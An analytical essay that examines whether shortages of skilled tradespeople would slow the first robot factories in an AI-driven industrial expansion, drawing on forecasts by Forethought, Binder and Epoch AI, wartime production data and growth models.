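# Whether the first robot factories in an AI-driven industrial expansion would need scarce skilled workers

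## Why the first robot factories are low-volume work

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can make more robots, machines and factories. AI systems design products, plan factories and direct the work, and robots do the physical part. Because the robots also build more robots and robot factories, the workforce grows along with its own output, which is impossible in an economy of human workers.

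Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, divides the process into three stages. The first is AI-directed labour, in which people do the physical work while an AI watches through a phone or other sensors and tells them what to do. In the second, robots and other machines replace the people. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the manufacturing. Forethought expects a set of factories full of different machines, each making parts for others, to reproduce the whole set together, rather than single robots to copy themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, draws a similar picture from US industrial statistics, with output doubling about once a year when automation is complete. Binder adds that the necessary factories and machines do not yet exist, and that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short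 supply.

The bootstrapping stage is the period between the first capable robots and the point where automated factories can expand without scarce human skills. Robot production enters this stage from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers worldwide built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and note that demand has not yet justified much investment in highly automated lines. Tesla was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid in July 2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

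A first factory involves a lot of bespoke work, which people do once or a few times to make, install or adjust something particular. Manufacturers usually give this work to skilled tradespeople, including toolmakers, machinists, electricians, maintenance technicians and automation integrators (who connect and program separate machines to run as one line).

### From a prototype to a second factory

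Figure's *BotQ* is an unusually detailed account of a robot maker setting up a factory. The company's prototype, Figure 02, relied heavily on parts cut from solid metal by computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which follow a program. Machining parts this way suits a prototype because an engineer can change a part by changing the program. But it is slow, and some parts spent over a week on a machine. It also needs machinists to read the drawings, set up the machine, align the cutting tools and the workpiece, and check the result. Precision machinists often make small batches or single items, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*.

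Figure redesigned the parts of its production robot, Figure 03, for moulding, die-casting and stamping. A part that used to take a week to make now takes under 20 seconds, but only once a complex steel mould exists. Moulds are a kind of tooling, the equipment a production line needs before it can make its product. Tooling also includes dies, which are metal forms that cut or shape material, and jigs and fixtures, which hold a part in position while someone works on it. Tool and die makers machine the pieces of a mould, file and grind them until they fit, polish the surfaces and test the finished tool. The work sometimes has to be accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch.

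Vernon points out in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that a mould or die can take months to deliver, even though a machine can often cut it from a block of tool steel within hours. Skilled labour and office work, especially in design and testing, account for most of the cost.

The next step is to design the production line. Figure hired people who had spent their careers doing this. They divided the robot's assembly into stations, chose the tools for joining parts, designed and bought the fixtures, and decided what to automate. Two early choices were a machine that greases motor gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and a robot that picks up, scans and tests battery cells faster than a person can. A factory may need only one or two of each machine, but someone still has to design it, machine its parts, assemble it and write its control program.

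AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* treats the assembly of unique parts into special production machinery as one of the hardest tasks to automate, but also one of the least important, because it is infrequent. That is a fair description of an economy that already has its factories, but in the bootstrapping stage this machinery has to be assembled before production can start.

The next step is commissioning, which means installing, connecting, adjusting and testing the equipment until it produces acceptable parts at the planned rate. Millwrights and machinery mechanics put the machines in place, electricians wire the line, and integrators make the machines work together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* describes the mechanics' and millwrights' trade as installing, maintaining and repairing factory equipment.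 Much of the time in commissioning goes to faults that don't appear in any drawing, such as two sensors wired the wrong way round or a clamp that closes a second later than the program allows for.

A commissioned line still starts slowly. Production engineers call the climb to full output the ramp-up, and *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* attributes the low yields and low rates of this period to operators not yet understanding the process well. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, use drug manufacture to explain why the trouble appears so late. Highly trained workers develop the process in small batches on very good equipment, but a regular workforce then has to run it in large quantities on equipment that often cannot hold the same tolerances.

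In a later post, Figure reported going from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, across more than 150 workstations. To do so, it had to check hundreds of suppliers against its inspection criteria and set up more than 50 inspection points within the build. Even then, only just over 80 per cent of robots passed the final tests first time, so somebody had to find out what was wrong with nearly one in five.

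The second factory should be easier, and the chipmaker Intel has a method for this. Since about 1991 it has followed a rule it calls "copy exactly." The production plant uses the same equipment and process as the development plant, and engineers may not improve anything until yields are high. As a result, yields at the production plant continue from the level the development plant had reached instead of dropping. The drawback is that Intel buys machines that are no longer the newest.

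A second robot factory can reuse the first one's drawings, control programs and work instructions, but it needs its own moulds and machines, and someone has to install and adjust them. Copying also requires keeping the design fixed. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, effort spent on learning adds to a plant's knowledge of its process, and every change to the process makes part of that knowledge obsolete. They find that delaying changes can be worthwhile even when the changes themselves cost nothing, particularly where initial knowledge is low, demand is rising steeply and learning is difficult. All three conditions would probably hold in the first robot factories. If an AI redesigned its robot every few months, its factories would have to keep restarting their ramp-up.

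The steps differ in how often the work recurs, as the table shows.

| How often | Work | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Once per design | Prototype parts, design of the moulds and special machines, first proven process, control programs | Engineers, machinists, toolmakers, integrators |
| Once per factory | Duplicate moulds and fixtures, building the special machines, wiring, installation, commissioning | Toolmakers, machinists, electricians, millwrights, integrators |
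| Once per robot | Assembly, routine testing, repair of units that fail | Assemblers and operators with short training; technicians for the repairs |

Maintenance continues for as long as the factory runs.

### When splitting up the work pays

Manufacturers have long used deskilling to manage with fewer skilled people. They redesign a job, usually by splitting it up and adding tools, so that people with little training can do it. Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Not all technological change is equal* that a job requires the highest skill that any task within it requires. If a ten-hour assembly job includes half an hour of difficult alignment, someone who can do the alignment has to work all ten hours. If the alignment is made a separate job, a novice can do the other nine and a half hours.

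Car assembly at Ford is the standard example. According to company histories cited in *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021), a worker's average cycle, the time before repeating the same operations, was 514 minutes before Ford divided the work finely, 2.3 minutes afterward, and 1.2 minutes with the moving assembly line of about 1913. Training took a long apprenticeship under craft production but only minutes on the assembly line.

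Splitting work into smaller tasks has a running cost, because each handover takes time and causes errors. At the optoelectronics plants that Combemale and colleagues measured, loading and unloading the machine made up more than a tenth of the production cost of many steps. The firm also pays a one-time cost before it sees any benefit, because engineers have to design the stations, fixtures, instructions and checks that let a novice do the work.

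The break-even volume is the number of units above which this redesign repays its cost:

N* = F / s

Here F is the cost of the redesign and s is the saving on each unit. As an illustration, suppose the redesign costs $2 million. A skilled worker takes 10 hours per unit at $80 an hour, or $800, and a novice takes 12 hours at $30 an hour, or $360. The saving is $440 a unit, so N* is $2 million divided by $440, or about 4,500 units.

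A factory building one robot a day, Figure's starting rate, would need more than twelve years to reach that number. At one robot an hour, around the clock, it would need a little over six months. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility, another humanoid maker, builds between 150 and 500 robots a year at its RoboFab plant. At that rate, it would need at least nine years.

Conventional automation is a poor substitute for workers at low volume. Combemale and colleagues theorise that a machine is harder than a person to move from one job to another, so at low volumes it stands idle and costs more than it saves. Vernon argues that robot arms replace hourly labour but need programmers, maintenance technicians and installers, and that an arm that needs reprogramming more than a few times a year can easily lose money.

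All of this counts dollars. In an industrial explosion investors might have plenty of money and still be unable to hire enough toolmakers. The break-even volume then needs a second version, counted in skilled hours:

N*ₕ = H / h

H is the number of skilled hours the redesign uses, and h is the number it saves on each unit. Suppose $800,000 of the $2 million above goes to 10,000 hours of skilled work at $80 an hour, and the rest goes to equipment and trial materials. The redesign saves 10 skilled hours a unit, so after 1,000 units, rather than 4,500, it has saved as many skilled hours as it used.

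The two break-even volumes get closer as skilled labour becomes more expensive. If the skilled wage rose to $300 an hour and other prices stayed the same, the redesign would cost $4.2 million and save $2,640 a unit, so the dollar break-even would fall to about 1,600 units. At even higher wages, it would approach 1,000. A severe shortage of skilled people therefore gives firms a reason to deskill sooner, and a bottleneck argument based on today's wages will overstate how long they would keep using craft methods.

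The redesign takes skilled hours at the start and saves them only later, so it makes the shortage worse for the first 1,000 units. The hours are also not interchangeable, because the redesign mostly takes the time of line designers and toolmakers, while the time it saves may be that of assembly technicians.

Whether work is low-volume also depends on what is being counted. Assembly is counted in robots, and Figure designed its first line to build up to 12,000 a year. That is well past either break-even, so even a first factory can give most of its assembly work to people with little training. Tooling is counted in moulds and commissioning in production lines, and a first factory has only a limited number of moulds, each different from the last, and perhaps one line. The case for a skilled-labour bottleneck is therefore much stronger for building factories than for running them.

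### The bottleneck argument in five premises

The argument that skilled labour would hold back the bootstrapping stage runs as follows:

1. The early tools, machines and production units are few of a kind.
2. At such volumes, deskilling does not pay.
3. So people who already have the skill must do the work.
4. Those people are few, and new ones are slow to train.
5. So they set the pace of the expansion.

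Premise 1 would be false if the expansion could start with equipment that factories already make in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and a planner could design the first robot factories around standard arms and standard machine tools. Vernon describes methods that avoid moulds and dies, such as laser cutting in place of stamping, and 3D printing of casting moulds. A planner could also order a hundred identical factories at once, so that even the special machines were made in batches of a hundred, but this would be risky because nobody would yet have run the design at full rate.

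Premise 2 would fail if the cost of redesign fell far enough. Much of that cost comes from cognitive work, such as planning the stations, designing fixtures, writing instructions and programming machines. If AI cut F in the example from $2 million to $20,000, the break-even volume would drop to about 45 units. SendCutSend, a US supplier of custom metal parts that Vernon discusses, is a partial precedent. Its software instantly prices a customer's design and generates the machine programs, and a part may need only a few minutes of human labour. However, sheet metal is an easier case than a precision mould.

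Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if the choice is between novices and existing skilled workers. One alternative is AI-directed labour, in which an untrained person does the physical work for the whole job and an AI supplies the knowledge. How far this works depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. Capable robots are another alternative. Binder notes that remotely controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that hardware under competent control can do skilled physical work. The finding that automation fails at low volume does not rule this out, because it depends on machines being specialised and costly to reassign, and Combemale and colleagues expect machine learning to make them more general and easier to share between jobs.

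The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had about 55,200 tool and die makers and 299,500 machinists in 2024. The Bureau projects that the number of toolmakers will fall by 11 per cent by 2034 as automation reduces demand for some of their tasks. An older edition of the Bureau's page said toolmakers needed four or five years of training. The Bureau also reports that mechanics usually need at least a year of training on the job and that most millwrights serve an apprenticeship. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) reports that many manufacturers already struggle to find skilled operators as populations age.

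Even so, several hundred thousand people is a large pool if the first factories need only a few thousand of them and can outbid their current employers. Denain and Rivière also judge that most jobs in robot factories would not need highly advanced skills, and that workers could be trained during construction. Their judgement is most convincing for assembly work. It applies less to the toolmakers and integrators needed before the line can start.

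Premise 5 can fail even if the other four hold, because something other than the skilled work may be slower. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Skilled work that can be done within that time adds no delay.

Binder offers a different reason for doubt. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works if most workers can pick up the remaining task. But if the task is finishing a mould or commissioning a line, the freed workers would first have to learn it, or an AI would have to be able to talk them through it.

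## Growth models that treat the early shortage as a delay

Forethought and Binder both estimate growth from the productivity of capital, meaning how much a given stock of factories and machines can make in a year. This stock grows slowly today because most output goes to consumers and because a new factory is useless without people to work in it. Once robots and AI can do the work, owners can reinvest most of what their factories make. The stock can then double in about the time it takes to produce its own value in new factories and machines. On this view, a shortage of toolmakers in the first years delays the expansion but doesn't change how fast it eventually grows.

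### From factory output to a doubling time

In their Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI cognitive labour.

One way is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, in the form of more factories and machines, it takes a year to reproduce itself. If it adds half as much, it takes two years. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since private plant and equipment across the whole US economy is worth about $27 trillion. The slip makes no difference to the result, which depends only on the ratio:

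5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

The note's summary table also inverts this formula, putting value added in the numerator, but the worked figures use the correct form. Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time. If new equipment started work as soon as it was made, the stock would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 48 per cent a year and double in about 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster may cost more. Forethought treats this as a small factor, because companies that really try have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which costs very roughly half as much as making the physical capital. Robots should cost less than that, and Forethought expects their ability to work day and night to more than make up for their cost. AI could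 also run the same factories better, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That brings the estimate to about one year or less.

Without the gain from better management, the estimate would stay near two years. That gain is based on very good workers being roughly twice as productive as average workers, and top firms roughly three times as productive as average firms. Multiplying these gives a factor of six, but Forethought considers that too aggressive because it is difficult to make new factories quickly. The difficulty of building the first factories therefore affects the estimate only by reducing this productivity gain.

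The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that AI control makes it twice as productive per hour, so it would earn about $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

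The five-month doubling time is too short, for two reasons. Manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over many years of production, so the $100,000 includes only a small charge for it. If they normally spread it over ten years, but the robot population doubles every year and needs new factories each time, the charge becomes ten times as large. Building quickly is also expensive. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling every five months would require building one within weeks.

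Forethought judges that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. The factory charge would then be five times as large, while a robot would earn, according to the note, six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times, since two years is 24 months. The conclusion still holds, because the factory is only part of a robot's cost and the total would rise by less than a factor of five.

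These corrections give a doubling time of one to two years. The price of a robot also includes human design and management, which AI could do much more cheaply. If design and management account for half the cost, the doubling time halves, to about one year or less. Forethought puts less weight on this estimate than on the one from manufacturing data.

The note's final answer is inconsistent. The main text gives about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", partly because the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

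Both estimates start with robots that can already do the physical work, and the second explicitly assumes they can do all of it as well as people. That includes finishing a mould or commissioning a line. Forethought expects the real transition to be easier than its hypothetical one in some ways, because people would still be helping and existing factories could switch to making robots before anyone had to build new ones. Switching would save the time needed to construct a building and its power supply. But a converted car plant would still need moulds and fixtures for the robot, and someone would have to commission the new line.

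### The maximum growth rate

Binder's calculation, in the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), is more detailed. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. In the first part, Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and had the best mix of industries for growth. This is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

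Each industry's output has to cover four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output, and Ax is the materials, parts and services that production uses up. Dx replaces worn-out capital, B(dx/dt) is the new capital needed for output to grow, and c is consumption. To find the maximum growth rate, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate r:

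(I − A − D)x = rBx

The matrix I stands for total output, so the left side is the output that remains after subtracting the inputs used up in production. The right side is the capital needed to grow at rate r.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 8 cents of capital. That leaves 42 cents to invest. If producing each dollar of yearly output takes 75 cents' worth of factories and machines, the growth rate r is 0.42 / 0.75, or 0.56 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, about 1.2 years.

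With real US data for 2017, covering 398 industries, the rate is also 0.56 a year. The calculation keeps each industry's production methods unchanged, except that robots and computing power replace the workers. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers. If equipment ran for the much longer hours possible for factories in a national emergency, the rate would be 0.79 a year and the economy would double in under 11 months.

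The cost of the robots hardly affects the result. If labour were free, r would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years. This is a good answer to the worry that early robots will be expensive because engineers build them in small numbers, but a weaker one to a shortage of skilled people, which money alone may not fix.

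A later part of the series gives payback times for individual industries, again with robots in place of workers. The payback time is how long an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers contributed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at about 29 days for machine tool manufacturing, 19 days for machine shops, and 1.6 years for electricity from solar panels, so energy looks like a much tighter constraint than toolmaking.

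These figures measure how productive the equipment is once a person or robot can operate it. A machine shop with no machinists would have the same payback time in the tables as a fully staffed one.

### The transition from today's economy

The US economy has the wrong mix of industries for maximum growth. It makes a lot of consumer goods and services, and relatively little machinery and metal. The second part of the series therefore models the transition using a simpler table of 71 industries. In this model, a planner decides how much to invest in each industry while keeping consumption at its present level. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows.

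Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. The model uses energy output as a rough measure of the size of the economy.

| Scenario | Maximum growth rate, per year | Energy output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
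|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as now | 0.57 | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, equipment used as now | 0.53 | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, equipment used almost continuously | 0.71 | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These results leave out the construction lag, the delay between spending resources on new capacity and that capacity starting to produce. The fastest current projects take about six months from breaking ground to operation, and most factories take one to two years. The model assumes that robots working around the clock could cut the average lag, across buildings and equipment, to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. Adding this lag delays the first doubling of energy output in the fastest scenario from 2.4 years to about four.

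The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. As a check, the series compares this path with a forecast by the research group Epoch AI and finds the two broadly similar. The comparison allows, in brackets, for an initial delay while the first robot factories start up, but does not quantify the delay.

The other direct reference to this stage is a caveat about construction lags. The model assumes a mature automated economy from the beginning, but early lags may be longer because people and AI systems are still learning automated construction. Investors may also take time to move their money. But industry will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition. The series leaves modelling these effects for later.

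Longer early lags could slow growth considerably. With a uniform lag of half a year, the fastest scenario takes 4.1 years to double energy output, and with a lag of a full year it takes 5.6. Each extra month of lag therefore delays the doubling by about three months, because machinery makes more machinery before it makes power stations, and the lag recurs in each round of production. If a shortage of integrators added six months to the commissioning of every new plant, the first doubling would come about a year and a half later.

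The tables can't show whether such a shortage would occur, because they record an industry's total purchases and its average use of capital. The 71-industry version combines mould makers with manufacturers of farm equipment in a single machinery industry. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, acknowledges a similar problem with computer chips, where a bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector". He also notes that the calculation assumes the research needed to create robotic workers is already complete.

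The third part of the series, which recalculates the maximum growth rate with better production methods, excludes the early shortage more directly. It counts the time a piece of equipment takes to make but not the time an order waits in the manufacturer's queue. This is reasonable for long-run growth, because a manufacturer with a long queue can expand. At the start, though, a queue is the most obvious sign that there are too few toolmakers.

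### How a small beginning can grow

Before the 71-industry model, the series gives a simpler one that makes the case for treating the early shortage as a delay especially clearly. Investors set up a separate automated sector, in which robots make more robots and factories. The rest of the economy sends it a steady supply of goods and services, and the sector reinvests everything it produces:

dK/dt = rK + sY

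K is the value of the automated sector's capital and t is time in years. The sector grows by itself at the maximum rate r. Y is the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and s is the share of it that investors send to the automated sector. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is:

K = (sY/r)(eʳᵗ − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If κ is the amount of capital needed for a dollar of yearly output, this happens when K = κY. Substituting that into the equation and solving for the time T gives:

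T = (1/r) ln(1 + rκ/s)

About 13 per cent of US output goes into structures, equipment and housing, and the series uses this share as a rough upper limit for s. At that limit, output would double in about five years. If investors contributed only 0.1 per cent of output, or about $30 billion a year for the United States today, output would still double in about 12 years. Setting r at 0.6 a year and κ at 3 gives similar doubling times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

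So a contribution 130 times smaller takes less than three times as long, because s is inside a logarithm. A sector that starts at half the size needs at most one extra doubling to catch up, which takes ln 2 / r, or a little over a year. One that starts at a tenth of the size needs a little over three extra doublings, or almost four years.

This is encouraging if skilled people are scarce, because the first automated factories could be few enough for existing toolmakers and integrators to build, and the output of those factories would supply the later ones. But the formula assumes that the automated sector grows at rate r from its first day, however small it is. To do that, the sector must be able to make and install everything it needs for growth, including moulds and special machines. If its robots can assemble other robots but can't make a new mould, its growth depends on the people who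 make moulds.

The contribution sY has a similar problem, because it is an amount of money that the model turns into working capital without delay. If only a few hundred people can commission a robot line, doubling s may raise their wages without producing many more lines.

### What a delay does to the date

Suppose the automated sector can't grow by itself for the first D years, because it still relies on scarce skilled workers. In the worst case, investors can build nothing useful during that time. The whole process then starts D years late:

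T = D + (1/r) ln(1 + rκ/s)

Each year of delay postpones the first doubling by one year.

In a better case, investors spend the waiting time building things that the automated sector will need later, such as power lines, factory buildings and standard machine tools. This capital doesn't reproduce itself yet, but after D years there is sYD of it. Starting the growth equation from that amount gives:

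T = D + (1/r) ln[(1 + rκ/s) / (1 + rD)]

The following table uses the same values as before, with investors contributing 13 per cent of output.

| Delay before the sector can grow by itself | First doubling if investors can build nothing useful | First doubling if they can stockpile capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 year | 5.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 years | 6.5 years | 5.2 years |
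| 3 years | 7.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 5 years | 9.5 years | 7.2 years |

If stockpiling works perfectly, a two-year delay sets the expansion back only about eight months. The actual setback would probably fall between the two columns, because much of the missing equipment would be the kind that only skilled people can make. A large stockpile would also have to be commissioned all at once when the delay ended.

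Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption would hardly matter next to the uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work people do, at a competitive cost) will arrive. It could arrive in 2030 or 2050. That comparison makes sense for forecasting the date of an industrial explosion from today, but a three-year delay matters more when asking what happens after capable robots exist, because it is two-thirds as long as the 4.5 years to the first doubling.

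A delay also matters when countries compete. If two countries' automated sectors both grow at 0.6 a year but one starts two years earlier, its sector will stay about 3.3 times as large as the other's for as long as that growth continues. Binder makes the same point with yearly doublings, where a two-year lead means four times the production. A country with many toolmakers and integrators could gain that lead even if its AI were no better.

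All of this treats D as a fixed number of years. But if every new factory needs the same number of scarce skilled hours, and the supply of those hours doesn't grow, the economy can add only a fixed number of factories each year and the shortage never ends. The shortage is only a delay if the skilled hours needed per factory fall or more people become able to supply them.

### Whether freed workers can do the last task in 20

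Binder argues that output could grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of people. This assumes that workers freed by automation can do the one task in 20 that machines can't. If only some of them can, output can't grow as much before the shortage begins.

Let φ be the share of all work that still needs people, and q the share of the workforce able to do it. Output can then grow by a factor of:

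G = q / φ

Binder's figure of 20 is for the case where φ is 0.05 and everyone can do the remaining task, so q is 1. If only a tenth of the workforce could do it, output could only double before those workers ran short. If only the people already doing it full time could do it, q would equal φ and output could not grow.

Toolmaking is close to that last case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fewer than one US worker in a thousand is a tool and die maker. The easiest people to retrain would be machinists, who outnumber toolmakers by more than five to one. If robots took over the machinists' ordinary work and every machinist became a toolmaker, there would be about 6.4 times as many toolmakers as before. That would be enough for fewer than three doublings of toolmaking. Demand for tools would also grow faster than the economy, because machinery is one of the industries that have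 to expand first.

Training new people would help later growth more than the first doubling. Toolmakers train for four or five years, so someone who started when the expansion began would qualify at about the time energy output first doubles in Binder's model.

Binder's closest reply is that people will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold. That growth would take around six years even in the fastest version of the 71-industry model, which has no construction lags, so there would be a fairly long time for research. But the reply depends on freed workers doing those tasks in the meantime. If they can't make moulds or commission production lines, the shortage begins with the first factories, and the economy doesn't get those six years of growth in which to solve it.

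The reply is stronger if the AI systems that start the expansion can already do the difficult work or guide an untrained person through it. Binder expects such AI to be capable of skilled physical work as soon as it has suitable machines to control, and also thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom. AI guidance would raise q, and capable robots would reduce φ. Either change could allow growth long before anyone had trained new toolmakers.

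## Forecasts that count factories, workers and parts

The growth models start from national statistics. Other forecasters start from existing plants and ask how many robots those plants could make, how many people they would employ and which parts would run out. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects far more, a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking).

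### Epoch AI's production forecast

Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs. In their scenario, demand is almost unlimited and funding is not a constraint, but ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers still run the expansion. The forecast mostly leaves out robots building robots, which would start to matter only once companies had deployed many capable robots. A companion document sketches where robots might first help build more robots.

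The starting point is production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

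Humanoid output is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore consider the quadruped trend more reliable.

To estimate how a surge in demand would affect production growth, they compare how fast production grew before and after past emergencies. In the table below, a figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

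| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

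Denain and Rivière multiply the current annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, a range drawn from the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped output, for example, now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The speed-up would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months instead of every ten.

They then suppose that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of faster growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million by the end of 2030.

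Wartime factories also needed toolmakers and machinists, so this method already accounts for any delay that a shortage of them caused during the war. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and the factories made different products from robot factories.

### Factories and gearboxes

The second method is to work out what a robot maker would have to build and buy. Denain and Rivière's figure for building a factory in China is six to nine months, compared with the usual 10 to 12. One of the better precedents is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Converting an existing US car plant takes 6 to 10 months, while building a new one takes two years or more, so conversion would save far more time in the West than in China.

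These times include some commissioning, since Denain and Rivière count installing precision equipment and developing the process as part of making a factory. However, Tesla was already building the same car in California when it opened the Shanghai plant, so Shanghai is a good guide to how long a second factory takes but is probably too optimistic for the first factory for a new robot.

The precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one, is the part most likely to run short. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Epoch's reference design, six are planetary reducers and four are cycloidal reducers. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. A third type of reducer would limit production to about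 1 million humanoids, and torque sensors and position encoders would limit it to about 1.25 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful.

Reducer makers' current plans suggest they will at least double today's output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think an increase of 10 to 30 times is plausible if demand surges, which would supply 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. But robots with very dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers.

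Denain and Rivière judge, from both factories and parts, that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production grows rapidly and new factories open on schedule, and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison's, partly because companies would spend much of the first year building factories.

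### The workforce for 10 million humanoids a year

Epoch's labour estimate starts from Agility's RoboFab plant, which has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60 per cent of the target:

6,000 / 70,000 = about 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Car factories produce about 0.1 cars per square foot, so this is a reasonable density for a mature plant. But RoboFab would have to make 12 to 40 times as many robots as it does now to reach it.

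At that density, 10 million humanoids a year need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. Building one such plant takes about 2,000 people, so building all 20 at once takes 40,000. Denain and Rivière estimate the operating staff from the ratio of operators to builders in other industries. Battery plants have about one operator per builder, which gives 40,000 operators. Car plants have two to three, which gives 80,000 to 120,000.

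RoboFab's own staffing plan points to a much larger number. Agility intends to employ 500 people there, and 110 million square feet is the area of about 1,570 RoboFabs:

1,570 × 500 = about 790,000 people

Building 10 million robots would take 1,000 plants and 500,000 people, even if every plant met Agility's full target. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that an estimate based on RoboFab's staffing would exceed the car-industry range, but they expect economies of scale to reduce it. Such a reduction is likely for a plant 80 times RoboFab's size, but the first robot factories will be small, like RoboFab.

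Even if companies could train most of these people during construction, as Denain and Rivière judge, the rest could still be scarce. If one operating job in ten required a trained technician, the factories would need 4,000 to 12,000 technicians on Epoch's figures, but about 79,000 at RoboFab's staffing level. Technicians also need working equipment to practise on. A first factory has none until commissioning is well under way, whereas people hired for the second factory can learn in the first.

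### Skilled workers outside the headcount

The estimate covers people who build and operate robot factories, but not the toolmakers who supply the moulds or the workers at parts suppliers and machine builders. It doesn't divide the 2,000 builders by trade, so the number of integrators is unclear.

The small number of toolmakers may be less of a problem than it seems. Suppose a humanoid has 200 different moulded parts and each mould makes one part every 20 seconds, day and night. Each mould then makes about 1.6 million parts a year, so making 10 million robots a year takes seven moulds for each part, or 1,400 in total. If each mould takes 500 hours of skilled work, they take 700,000 hours altogether, which is a year's work for 350 people, or less than 1 per cent of US toolmakers. Even if these assumptions understate the work by a factor of ten, it would still be feasible, provided the design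 stayed fixed.

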